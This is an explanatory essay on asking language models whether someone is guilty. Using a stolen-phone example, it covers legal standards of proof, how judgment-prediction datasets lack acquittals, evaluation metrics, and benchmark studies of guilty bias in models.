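# Language Models and Judgments of Guilt

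## What is asked when a model is asked whether someone is guilty

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use them, mostly through chatbots, to ask whether a suspect committed a crime, whether a defendant in the news is guilty or how a trial will end, and some prosecutors and researchers give them similar tasks. The reply may be a label such as "guilty", a score, a predicted verdict or an ordinary sentence about what somebody did. A guilt-like judgment is any output, in any of these forms, that marks a person as an offender or wrongdoer. Criminal courts have old and fairly detailed rules about when anyone may make such a judgment, but the rules are of little use until it is clear what the person asking wants to know.

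Take a small case. Police stop a man outside a railway station and find in his jacket a phone that its owner reported stolen an hour earlier. He tells them that he meant to return it, and they arrest him. Somebody types these facts into a chatbot and asks whether the man is guilty. The question could mean any of the following:

1. Did he take the phone?
2. Is he guilty of a crime in law?
3. What will the court decide?
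4. Will he commit crimes in future?
5. Is he morally to blame?

### Five questions about one phone

Whether a man took a phone is a question about a past event. Having it an hour later is some evidence that he took it, but he could also have found it on a bench or bought it from the thief. Camera footage, the phone's location record, or the owner's memory of the moment it went missing would help. His statement that he "meant to return it" helps less than it seems to, because he might have taken the phone and then changed his mind, or he might never have taken it.

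Suppose footage shows a man taking a phone from a café table, and he says he meant to return it that evening. The footage doesn't settle whether he is legally guilty, because theft requires more than taking. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the Chinese definition: the offender must be at least 16, must steal a large amount of property or steal repeatedly, and must act intentionally and for the purpose of illegal possession. English law requires, among other things, that he intended to deprive the owner of the phone permanently. Lawyers call each of these required facts an element of the offence. If he did mean to return the phone that evening, he probably did not steal it under either definition. The useful evidence now concerns his state of mind, such as whether he switched the phone off or rang a number stored in it, and whether he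 was walking towards the café or away from it.

Forecasting the court's decision requires different information: how the local court has treated similar defendants, whether the owner will testify, and whether the judge will admit the footage. Courts also make mistakes. A man who stole the phone may go free because the owner has moved abroad, and a man who meant to return it may be convicted because the jury did not believe him.

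A verdict on whether a man stole a phone doesn't settle whether he will offend later, since a thief may never steal again and an innocent person may steal next year. A forecaster would look at what happened to many people of similar age, record and circumstances. This shows how often people in that group offend, which is poor evidence about who stole the phone.

Moral blame may not match the factual or legal answer. If he grabbed the phone to call an ambulance and then forgot he was holding it, few people would blame him, though he certainly took it. If he took it from a former friend to make her panic for an evening, always meaning to give it back, he may be innocent of theft and still have behaved badly. The evidence about blame concerns his motives and what else he could have done, and two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether he is to blame.

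A reply of "he is probably guilty" could therefore be right that the man took the property but wrong that he committed theft. It could also predict the verdict accurately and still be unfair to him. The user cannot tell which applies unless the question or the reply makes it clear.

### Who must prove guilt, and how firmly

The rules of criminal procedure mainly govern guilt in law. Article 14(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, gives everyone facing a criminal charge the presumption of innocence, "the right to be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights has almost the same wording. Neither article specifies who must prove guilt (the burden of proof) or how strong the proof must be (the standard of proof).

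The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, has since filled both gaps in its *General Comment No. 32* (2007). It interprets Article 14(2) to mean that the prosecution bears the burden of proof, that guilt cannot be presumed before it is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and that the accused has the benefit of any remaining doubt.

European case law is close to this, with some qualifications. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 (criminal limb) Presumption of innocence* (2025), a summary by the court's registry, adds that judges must not start with the preconceived idea that the accused committed the offence. It also says that the burden may shift to the defence once the prosecution has made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, and that states may use legal presumptions within reasonable limits. A court might well expect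 a defendant found with a phone an hour after its theft to explain how they got it, but it would have difficulty justifying a demand for proof that no defendant could supply.

The presumption of innocence is distinct from the high standard of proof, though the two are easily confused. The trial judge in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Coffin v. United States* (1895) seems to have treated them as the same. Francis and Percival Coffin were accused of helping the president of an Indianapolis bank misapply its money. The judge explained reasonable doubt to the jury at length, but refused a defence request to tell them that the law presumes innocence. The argument for upholding the refusal was that the instruction on doubt already contained the presumption.

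The Supreme Court disagreed. It described the presumption as something the jury has from the start and weighs along with the evidence, and reasonable doubt as a state of mind that the weighing may produce. In the court's words, "one is a cause, the other an effect". The court also found a second error, which it called fundamental. The trial judge had told the jury, in substance, that the burden had shifted to the defendants to show that their acts were lawful.

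Scholars objected to the claim in *Coffin* that the presumption of innocence is evidence, and in *Taylor v. Kentucky* (1978) the Supreme Court described it more modestly, as shorthand for the right of the accused to remain inactive until the prosecution has met its burden. The presumption still matters in practice, because a reader can hold to a very high standard of proof and still go wrong at the outset by assuming that a file describes an offender and looking for something in it that would clear him. Whether the presumption can also serve as a starting probability is a harder question. The *Coffin* opinion retells a Roman anecdote about Numerius, a governor on trial before the Emperor Julian, who simply denied the charge. When his accuser complained that nobody would ever be guilty if a denial were enough, Julian answered, "If it suffices to accuse, what will become of the innocent?"

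*In re Winship* (1970) clearly shows how much the standard of proof matters, because the trial judge in effect gave two answers on the same evidence. A 12-year-old boy was accused of entering a locker and stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The New York judge said the evidence convinced him. When the boy's lawyer objected that it did not amount to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but still found against the boy, because the state's juvenile statute required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The boy went to a training school for 18 months, and the authorities could extend his stay year by year until he turned 18.

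New York's highest court upheld the finding by four votes to three and suggested that the difference between the standards was "tenuous". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, noting that the difference had decided the case. It held that the Constitution protects the accused against conviction without proof beyond a reasonable doubt "of every fact necessary to constitute the crime", and that the same protection covers a child who faces confinement for such an act. The court gave two main reasons, the defendant's liberty and the stigma of a conviction. The concern about stigma applies to some extent whenever someone calls a named person guilty.

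To convict the man with the phone in an American court, the prosecution would have to prove his intent to the same standard as the taking, so a strong case on the taking could not make up for a weak one on intent. Justice Harlan wrote in his separate opinion in *Winship* that people who decide disputed facts never learn with certainty what happened. They form a belief about what probably happened, and the standard of proof sets how confident they should be before acting on it. A request for a verdict is therefore incomplete if it doesn't name a standard of proof.

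### What "not guilty" establishes

If the court acquits him, the verdict establishes only that the prosecution did not prove its case, not that he left the phone alone or meant to return it. Still, under Article 14(7) of the Covenant the state may not try him again for the same offence once the acquittal is final, and the European court requires officials not to treat him afterwards as though he were in fact guilty.

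*A Constitutional Clash Averted* (Graham, 2024) recounts a case in which these two sides of an acquittal conflicted. British courts had convicted Hallam of murder and Nealon of attempted rape, then quashed both convictions after new evidence undermined the prosecution's case against each man. Both asked for compensation. Since 2014, the British scheme has paid only where a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the applicant did not commit the offence, and the Justice Secretary rejected both claims.

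The men argued that this left two official decisions on the same facts, one acquitting them and one in substance declaring them not innocent. They said the stigma would stay with them if an acquittal meant no more than reasonable doubt about their guilt. The government replied that the scheme concerned only the effect of the new fact and required no one to question their innocence.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted part of the men's case. Its 2024 judgment described acquitted people as "innocent in the eyes of the law" and held that the presumption of innocence applied to the compensation decision. But the court found no violation, by 12 votes to 5 (press release, 2024). The dispute is about what counts as calling someone guilty. The majority held that an authority breaches the presumption after an acquittal if it imputes criminal liability by conveying the opinion that the person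 is guilty to the criminal standard, but not if it only refuses to find innocence proved.

The ruling is hard on the two men, and five judges dissented. But it shows that a case can fall between proof of guilt and proof of innocence, and an acquittal alone does not show how close the case was to either. A civil court may even apply its lower standard of proof to the same facts and order an acquitted man to pay for the phone, provided that it does not call him a criminal. A user who makes a model choose between "guilty" and "innocent" leaves it no way to describe a case in between. "The court found him not guilty" reports the verdict accurately, while "he did not do it" and "he got away with it" both go beyond it.

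### Arrest, charge and conviction

News reports and police files usually describe people before any court has decided anything. The state may arrest and charge someone on much weaker grounds than it needs to convict them. The Covenant prohibits arbitrary arrest but does not specify how much suspicion an arrest requires, so national law sets the thresholds. The thresholds in England and Wales and in the US federal system are typical enough to serve as examples.

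| Stage | England and Wales | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | An officer has reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence | An officer has probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed an offence |
| Charge | A prosecutor normally needs a realistic prospect of conviction, so that a court is more likely than not to convict, and a public interest in prosecuting | For serious offences, a grand jury finds probable cause, usually after hearing only the prosecutor's evidence |
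| Conviction | The jury or magistrates are sure of guilt | The jury finds proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element |

It can be reasonable to suspect more people of a crime than committed it. If the police find the stolen phone on the back seat of a car, between two passengers who blame each other, they may have grounds to arrest both, even if only one of them took it.

A charge means more than an arrest, at least in England, but it does not establish guilt. Suppose a prosecutor accurately estimates the chance of conviction at 55 per cent in each of a hundred cases. All of them pass the evidential part of the English test for charging, yet about 45 of the defendants will not be convicted. We also don't know how many of the hundred did what the charge alleges. The prosecutor has made no mistake, because the test exists to decide which cases deserve a trial, and "there is enough to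 charge" accurately reports that a case has passed it.

The presumption of innocence applies throughout this period. According to *Right to a Fair Trial* (2021), a guide to the European case law, it already protects a person during the pre-trial investigation. Article 10 of the Covenant normally requires prisons to keep accused people apart from convicted ones and treat them as unconvicted. The UN Human Rights Committee warns against inferring guilt from the length of someone's pre-trial detention, and adds that a refusal of bail does not affect the presumption. Case summaries often include such details, and a careless person or model may take them as evidence of guilt.

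The European court also allows officials to voice a suspicion but not to declare guilt before a court has found it. A police spokesman could tell reporters that officers suspect the man of taking the phone, but calling him "the thief" would breach Article 6(2). According to the European Court of Human Rights registry, neither the lack of any intention to prejudge the case nor a later conviction would necessarily excuse the breach. A statement by a court or an official can also breach the article without any formal finding, if its reasoning merely suggests a belief in guilt. These rules bind public authorities, and private speakers come under different ones, but any writer can follow the same distinction.

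### How a language model produces a verdict

*Large Language Models in Law* (Lai, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers train such a model on vast amounts of unlabelled text, then refine it by fine-tuning it on selected material and by reward modelling, in which a scoring program steers it towards replies that people rate highly. In use, the model converts the user's text into numbers, gives more weight to some parts than to others, and computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces the word "guilty" in the same way as any other word. The probability of that word depends on the facts as the user typed them, the phrasing of the question and the patterns the model acquired in training. It is the probability that the word comes next in the text, which need not match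 the probability that the man stole the phone. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some search for further documents. Both can improve the answer a good deal, though the model still works from whatever material the user supplied or the search found.

A model can give a verdict from a prompt alone, without a trial. Before a criminal court may convict, the accused must learn the charge and have time to prepare a defence, with access to the prosecution's material, including anything in it that helps the defence. The accused also has the right to attend, to question the prosecution's witnesses and to call others, as the UN Human Rights Committee sets out. If a user types that the police found a stolen phone on a man and asks for a verdict, the model can answer fluently and confidently, although nobody has questioned the owner and the user may have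 left out what the man said.

Researchers study a version of this question in a standard task called legal judgment prediction. A program receives a written account of events, called the fact description, and predicts the charge, verdict or sentence a court would give. In the branch that An and colleagues study, the program reads the description as a sequence of words and picks a charge, such as fraud or theft, from a fixed list.

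## Who wrote the facts, and when

In most datasets, the fact description given to the model comes from a court's written judgment. In some, it comes from an indictment, the document in which a prosecutor sets out the charge. The model gets only the facts that the court or prosecutor chose to include, usually after deciding that the accused was guilty, or at least probably guilty.

### From police report to judgment

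Suppose the phone in the man's jacket went missing from a café table. The arresting officer writes down when the owner reported the loss, where the phone turned up, what the man said about returning it, and that a waiter saw two customers near the table. This account is already incomplete, because it answers only the questions the officer asked, and he may not have looked very hard for the second customer once he had found the phone.

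A prosecutor who charges the man with theft has to allege every element of the offence. The indictment might state that the defendant "took the phone from the table, intending to keep it". It leaves out the second customer and the man's explanation, which the prosecutor did not believe. It also presents his intention, which nobody could observe, as plainly as the position of the table. This is proper in an indictment, which tells the accused what the prosecution will try to prove, but it becomes misleading when somebody pastes the text into a chatbot as "the facts".

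At the trial, the court hears the owner, the waiter and the man, and must decide the points they dispute. If it convicts, the judgment may record as a finding that the man waited for the owner to leave before he took the phone, even though he denied it and only the waiter said so. Judges often summarise the defence and explain why they rejected it, but they may do so in another part of the judgment, so a researcher who extracts only the facts can leave out the dispute.

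Whole cases drop out as well. The police release some suspects, prosecutors decline to charge others, and a few defendants win at trial. In 2025, Chinese prosecutors received the cases of 1.75 million people for a decision on charging, according to Shan (单, 2026), a reporter for the prosecution service's newspaper. *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the draft annual work report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body, gives a figure of 1.404 million people prosecuted that year. The gap of roughly 350,000 is not an exact count of people prosecutors let go, because a review can run from one year into the next. But anyone whose case ended with the prosecutor is missing from a dataset of criminal judgments.

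### CAIL2018 and the missing acquittals

Much of the research on criminal cases uses one such dataset, *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). Xiao and colleagues started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, a public database of the Supreme People's Court, and kept only those that contained a judgment. They used the section on the facts as the model's input, and a pattern-matching program extracted the relevant law articles, the charge and the prison term from the section on the result. They then removed cases with several defendants, along with charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, which left 2,676,075 cases with 202 different charges. In the example they print, the defendant is named Hu, the charge is intentional injury and the prison term is 12 months.

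Xiao and colleagues describe no label for "not guilty". A model trained on these cases learns to choose which crime the defendant committed and cannot answer that the defendant committed none. Given the case of the man with the phone, it might rate theft and handling stolen goods as about equally likely, but it would have to pick a charge.

A program can score well on this task by learning the ten most common charges, which cover 79% of the dataset. One fairly simple neural network named the right charge in 97.6% of the test cases, but when Xiao and colleagues gave every charge equal weight, it found on average only 21.4% of the cases belonging to a charge.

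Acquittals would also have been rare in the data. Dui Hua, an American human rights group that follows Chinese courts, compiled figures from the official China Law Yearbook and found that the acquittal rate fell below 0.1% in 2010 and has stayed there. In 2022 the courts acquitted 631 of 1,431,585 defendants, or 0.044%. At a rate of 0.1%, a dataset the size of CAIL2018 would contain fewer than 2,700 acquittals even if its makers had kept them all.

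More recent figures are no higher. Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) reports that in 2024 only 418 people were acquitted or found not criminally liable in cases brought by public prosecutors, about 0.03%. Caixin's *Why China’s Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) gives the Supreme People's Court's total for 2021 to 2025 as 3,221 acquittals, down 41.2% from the previous five years. That is over 600 a year, well above the 2024 figure, and private prosecutions, which victims bring without the public prosecutor, probably explain part of the difference. China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China (2018- 2023)* (2023) reports that 2,097 of an earlier total of 4,772 acquittals came from private prosecutions.

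A rate this low could mean that prosecutors bring charges only when the evidence is overwhelming, or that courts convict people they should acquit. The legal experts in Caixin's 2025 report point to cautious courts and to a system that ties prosecutors' evaluations to conviction rates. Dui Hua describes an unspoken rule under which prosecutors may withdraw a weak indictment, or work with judges to arrange a lighter punishment and avoid a "not guilty" verdict. If that is right, some of the convictions in the data hide serious doubts about the evidence, and a model trained to reproduce them learns the courts' reluctance to acquit along with the law.

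China is an extreme case. Dui Hua notes that discussions there often mention five per cent as a normal acquittal rate, although nobody has clearly defined "normal". But in any country where prosecutors screen cases before trial, the suspects who reach court are an unrepresentative group.

### A model that always answers "guilty"

At China's 2022 acquittal rate, courts would convict 99,956 of every 100,000 defendants and acquit 44. A program that printed "guilty" every time, without reading the cases, would score 99.956% on a test made up of these cases. If we count the 44 acquitted people as the innocent ones, its false guilty rate (the share of innocent cases that it labels guilty) would be 100%.

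A program that reads the files and identifies 40 of the 44 acquitted people, but wrongly clears one in every hundred of those convicted, makes about 1,004 mistakes and scores 99.0%. That ranks it below a program that reads nothing and always answers "guilty". Even if five per cent of defendants were acquitted, always answering "guilty" would score 95%.

Researchers therefore often use a measure called F1, which they calculate separately for each label. It combines precision, the share of cases given the label that deserved it, with recall, the share of cases deserving the label that the program found:

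F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each label's score runs from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 is the plain average over all the labels. The program that always answers "guilty" gets almost 1 for guilty cases and 0 for acquittals, so its macro-F1 is about 0.50. The program that reads the files gets only 0.53, because it predicts 40 acquittals correctly and roughly 1,000 wrongly. Macro-F1 therefore exposes the strategy of always answering "guilty", but it also penalises false alarms about a rare label very heavily.

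A dataset can also include acquittals without labelling them separately. In *The Judge Variable*, a study of French custody rulings that also reviews research on predicting court decisions, Zambrano (2025) criticises the labels Peng used for some 218,000 Taiwanese criminal cases. One label covered everything from acquittal to a prison term under four months, and it applied to 57% of the cases. A program could predict this label correctly every time without distinguishing an acquitted defendant from one sentenced to three months in prison. Zambrano suggests predicting first whether the defendant is guilty and then, if so, the sentence.

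### The cases that prosecutors dropped

Some researchers have added innocent cases to the Chinese data, and others have collected real acquittals from Korea. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (LJP stands for legal judgment prediction), Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead studied an earlier stage, the prosecutor's decision. They gathered decisions that Chinese prosecutors' offices had published up to March 2026 and kept 4,630 cases covering 190 charges. For each case, the model reads about the suspect, the procedure so far, and the facts with a list of evidence, then chooses the prosecutor's decision from four possibilities. These would apply to the phone roughly as follows.

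| Decision | Ground | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | The prosecutor considers that the suspect committed a crime and should face punishment | He took the phone to sell it |
| Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence | The evidence does not reach the legal threshold | Either of two customers could have taken it |
| Statutory non-prosecution | The conduct is no crime, or the law excludes liability | He mistook it for his own |
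| Discretionary non-prosecution | The prosecutor finds a crime but waives punishment | He stole it, then returned it and apologised |

Lu and colleagues tested seven models on this task and on choosing the charge in 4,000 cases from CAIL2018. The first two columns of figures give macro-F1 on the two tasks, and the others give F1 for each decision not to prosecute.

| Model | Charge | Prosecutor's decision | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary |
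|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Six of the seven models were clearly worse at choosing among four decisions than among about 200 charges. All seven recognised prosecutions well, with F1 between 0.87 and 0.93. The small GPT-OSS-20B labelled about 84% of the cases correctly but almost never recognised insufficient evidence, which is close to the empty strategy in the worked example. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact scores probably matter less than this pattern.

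Part of the pattern comes from the mix of cases. On a set of 100 cases, with 25 for each decision, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.85 on statutory non-prosecution, against 0.56 on the full set. Most cases in the full set are prosecutions, so a few mistakes about them can outnumber the correct answers on a rare decision. Lu and colleagues defend the uneven mix as realistic. But they say that prosecutors publish decisions not to charge far less often than decisions to charge, so a real office would handle a larger share of the rare kinds than this benchmark contains.

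They then tried several ways to improve the results. More time to reason helped some models up to a point. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on the 100 cases rose from 0.58 to 0.64, then fell to 0.41 at the highest reasoning setting. Adding legal definitions or worked examples to the prompt raised the average for most models but made some of them worse on particular decisions.

The most instructive attempt used reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it each time it gave the prosecutor's answer in the required format. When cases of insufficient evidence made up 55% of the training examples, the share of such cases the model found in the test rose from 24% to 91%, but its precision fell from 64% to 8%. The model had learned to answer "insufficient evidence" more often, with little sign that it had become better at recognising those cases. A developer can't correct a guilty bias, the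 tendency to find guilt more often than the facts warrant, simply by training the model on more cases that ended without a charge.

Lu and colleagues treat the label "prosecution" as implying guilt with punishment and "discretionary non-prosecution" as implying guilt without it. Both labels reflect a prosecutor's view that the suspect is guilty, so a model that gives the same answer has only predicted an official decision.

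### Forecasting a verdict, or finding it in the text

A user who asks what a court will decide wants a forecast, which may use only information available before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride, in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), argue that most of the research instead either identifies outcomes, by finding the verdict in the text of a judgment, or categorises finished judgments by outcome. Both tasks can be useful for organising an archive, but neither helps a defendant who is still waiting for trial.

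Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) report in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions and found that only 12 did so. Many of the others gave the program text from the judgment, which included the outcome. Computer scientists call this leakage, and it inflates accuracy. Accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made real forecasts.

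CAIL2018 avoids the crudest form of leakage because Xiao and colleagues separated the facts from the result, but the facts still come from a court that knew the result. Testing on new cases doesn't solve this. In the competition built on the dataset, according to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the organisers waited until the contestants had fixed their final models and then tested them on 35,922 newly appearing documents, so no contestant could have memorised the answers. But each new document was also a finished judgment, so the contestants' programs were still sorting cases that had already been decided.

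Small differences in a court's wording can reveal its verdict. Zambrano describes a drafting habit of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with *alors selon le moyen que* ("whereas, according to the ground of appeal"). When it overturns the lower court, it writes *alors que* ("whereas"). One group of researchers reported accuracy of 97% to 98.6% on this court's decisions, and Zambrano suspects that their programs had learned to spot such phrases. Somebody drafting an appeal could not use a program like that, because the court has not yet written its decision.

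Lu and colleagues looked for similar clues in the prosecutors' documents. For instance, a statement that the evidence was lawfully collected and sufficient rules out a decision that it was insufficient. They had a language model flag such passages, and legal experts removed them. Where the facts were too brief to support the prosecutor's decision, the experts also added small amounts of material, trying to preserve the original meaning. The additions make the cases easier to read, but they also make the facts fit the prosecutor's decision more closely. A defence lawyer might have wanted to point out that the original account was too thin to support that decision.

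A forecaster would still lack information even if every clue were removed. Kapoor and colleagues note that the available documents may omit much of what matters in a case, that judges interpret arguments differently, and that laws and precedents change. Zambrano cites an experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a program given only the judges' surnames predicted 65% of outcomes correctly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a well-tested system could help lawyers find common errors in their own briefs, but they oppose using one to decide cases or to make final recommendations to whoever decides them.

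### Starting from the evidence

One reply to this criticism is to change what the model reads. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) agree that a court's findings come too late to be useful, since the judge usually settles them only when reaching a judgment. The parties normally have their evidence much earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore give a model the claims and the list of evidence, ask it to predict what the court will find, and then use those predicted facts to predict the judgment.

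In their example, a landlord in a lease dispute claimed about 142,000 yuan and offered evidence that the tenant was still in the premises on 7 July. The tenant produced a closure application and a chat record to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan. Anyone who reads the judge's findings starts with the move-out date settled, although it was the main point in dispute before the trial.

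Liu and colleagues tested six models on 657 Chinese civil cases. For each claim, the model had to predict whether the court would support it fully, support it in part or reject it. The four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy from the evidence alone, 48.2% when they first predicted the facts, and 50.5% when they received the court's own findings. Predicting the facts closed 38.5% of the gap between using the evidence alone and using the court's findings, but that gap was less than four percentage points. The two smaller models, which specialised in law, did worse with predicted facts than without them. All six models are now old, and current ones might do considerably better on each version of the task.

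The gain also depended on whether the defendant had submitted evidence. When the defendant had submitted none, predicting the facts raised the general-purpose models' average from 51.6% to 54.4%. When both sides had submitted evidence, it rose only from 43.6% to 44.1%. Across all six models, when the defendant had submitted no evidence, the predictions were right 76% of the time if the plaintiff won on every claim and 12% of the time if the plaintiff lost on every claim. It looks as though the models tended to favor the plaintiff when they had only the plaintiff's evidence.

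That result should worry anyone who gives a model only the prosecution's case, although Liu and colleagues studied civil disputes, which have a different standard of proof. A criminal court might have more reason to reject an unanswered accusation. They used GPT-4o, one of the six models they tested, to extract the lists of evidence from finished judgments, then checked the lists by hand. These lists are closer to what the parties knew before trial, but they still depend on what the judge chose to write down. A real test of forecasting would need the case file from before the hearing.

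### Checking an account before using it

A user can usually check who wrote an account, and when, in a few minutes. The author is not always the person named on it. A news story about an arrest often repeats a police statement, which effectively makes the police its author. Some researchers have given ChatGPT police reports, which avoid the court's hindsight but come from officers who may already have made an arrest.

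A source's date shows what its author could have known. A story from the morning after the arrest cannot include a later analysis of the phone's location record, and an article written after a conviction may state as fact something the defendant denied throughout the trial. The user should also find out what stage the case had reached, because "the defendant took the phone" is an allegation in an indictment and a finding in a judgment. If the model is asked to forecast the decision, the user has to remove everything written after it, including the court's summary of the facts.

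Listing the people who were there also helps show whose account is missing. In the phone case, those people are the owner, the waiter, the second customer and the man himself. If the user has only the indictment, the user can say so in the prompt: "This is what the prosecution alleges. I do not have the defendant's answer, and nobody has traced the second customer."

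## Checking every element of the offence before naming one

Once a user knows whose account the facts come from, the next step is to compare those facts with the legal definition of the crime. In England and Wales, the *Theft Act 1968* defines theft in one sentence, which lawyers usually divide into five elements. The defendant must have appropriated something, which roughly means treating it as his own. It must have been property, and it must have belonged to somebody else. He must also have acted dishonestly and intended to deprive the owner of it permanently.

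The footage and the owner's evidence cover the first three elements in the case of the man filmed taking the phone from the café table. He disputes the other two, dishonesty and intention, by saying that he meant to return the phone.

Some of these words have a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. If he had found the phone on a bench and kept it, he would not have been dishonest under section 2 of the *Theft Act 1968* if he believed that the owner could not be found by taking reasonable steps. That belief is more plausible if the phone's battery was dead than if it kept ringing. The prosecution does not have to show that he hoped to gain anything, so a model that clears him because he never tried to sell the phone has relied on something that is not an element of the offence.

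Definitions also differ between countries. An old phone worth very little might fall short of the "relatively large amount" in Article 264 of the Chinese criminal code, while English law sets no minimum value. The English text of the article in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) also does not mention intention. The requirement that a thief act for the purpose of illegal possession comes from the theory courts use to apply the article. A model given only the statute's wording could therefore miss the element that matters most in this case.

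### Four elements or three stages

According to An and colleagues, nearly all Chinese criminal judges justify their decisions with the four-element theory, under which a crime requires a subject, an object, conduct and a mental state. The subject is the person who committed the offence and can bear responsibility for it. The object is whatever the law protects and the offence harmed, such as a person's property. The conduct is the harmful act, and the mental state is intent or negligence.

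Courts in Germany, South Korea and Japan use a three-stage test. The court decides first whether the facts fit the definition of the offence, then whether the act was unlawful, and finally whether the person is culpable, meaning the law can hold them personally responsible. The first stage includes both subjective elements, such as intent, and objective ones, such as the taking of property in a theft. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) contrasts this division with the four-element theory.

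The two theories cover much the same ground but place some questions differently.

| Question | Four-element theory | Three-stage test | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he old enough? | Subject | Third stage | He is 30 |
| Did he harm something the law protects? | Object | First stage | The phone belonged to someone else |
| Did he do the prohibited act? | Conduct | First stage | Footage of him taking a valuable phone |
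| Did he mean to keep it? | Mental state | First stage | Only his statement that he did not |
| Did he have a justification, such as self-defence? | Outside the four elements | Second stage | Nothing |
| Could he understand and control what he did? | Subject | Third stage | Nothing |

The missing mental state rules out theft under the four-element theory, even if the other three elements are clear. It also ends the three-stage test at the first stage, so the court never considers justification or mental illness.

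Where the analysis stops affects what anyone can fairly say about the person. Suppose the man deliberately knocked a phone from the hand of somebody hitting him with it, and the phone broke. He intended to damage property, but he had a justification, so the analysis stops at the second stage. A 14-year-old who stole a phone to sell it would reach the third stage, and it would be wrong to report that nobody took the phone.

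Mistakes can also end the analysis at different stages. In *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to correct guilty bias, the instructions to the model that writes test cases place ignorance of a relevant fact at the first stage. An example is a man who buys a phone without knowing that it is stolen. If he knew all the facts but relied on a wrong answer from the authorities about whether his conduct was legal, the mistake belongs at the third stage and counts only if he could not have avoided it.

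Chinese scholars still argue about which theory is better. In *JUREX-4E*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the four-element theory for a reference work on 155 Chinese charges, mainly because it dominates in practice. They also tested whether a language model could describe the elements of a crime. For six complicated crimes, they gave the model the relevant articles and a definition of each element, then asked legal experts to score the results. The model's descriptions averaged 3.96 out of 5, against 4.60 for those written by experts. The gap was wider on completeness (3.79 against 4.65).

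A detail missing from the description of an offence can decide a case. Robbery in China requires violence, coercion or something similar, and a short description might include only that. In one case the experts consulted, a man lured his victim into a room, locked the door and took 170,000 yuan. The court held that locking the door was violence because it was enough to suppress resistance. A current model would probably write a fuller description than the one in this test, but a user should still check the model's list of elements against the statute and, if possible, the cases.

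### Deleting one element from the facts

An and colleagues were the first to test directly whether models that predict charges respect the presumption of innocence. The dataset CAIL2018 included no innocent people, so they added some. They collected decisions not to prosecute from the Chinese prosecutors' website, and two law graduates read each one. Only a small part concerned innocent suspects; in others, for example, the suspect had died. The graduates kept 462 cases, and An and colleagues named the enlarged dataset CAIL-I.

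They then tested five models on it. Three were fairly simple neural networks, and the other two, BERT and Lawformer, were early language models that could classify a text but not hold a conversation. The five models' accuracy ranged from 82.4% to 91.0%, which is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the cases were convictions.

For the main experiment, An and colleagues used 685 guilty cases covering seven charges that lawyers find hard to tell apart, including robbery and misappropriation of funds. Two law students had labelled which of a crime's four elements each sentence concerned. An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element and ran the models again. A crime requires all four elements, so they expected the answer to change to "innocent". The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model kept its original charge.

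| Model | Subject deleted | Mental state deleted | Conduct deleted | Object deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 84 | 78 | 57 | 69 |
| TopJudge | 77 | 67 | 57 | 64 |
| FewShot | 83 | 75 | 62 | 74 |
| BERT | 92 | 87 | 70 | 83 |
| Lawformer | 92 | 88 | 71 | 84 |

Lawformer was the most accurate of the five on complete cases and the least affected by the deletions. It still named the same charge 88% of the time when all the sentences labelled as concerning the defendant's mental state were deleted. Its probability for "innocent" rose after a deletion, but usually not by enough to change its answer.

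These figures probably overstate the fault a little. Deleting the sentence that states an intention does not always remove the evidence of it. If a man cut a security cable before taking a phone from a shop display, a court could infer much about his intention from the cut cable. The students also disagreed fairly often about the labels (their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some relevant sentences may not have been deleted. But the figures err in the other direction too. A model that changed its answer may have switched to a different charge, and the share of cases that became "innocent" could be much smaller than the table suggests.

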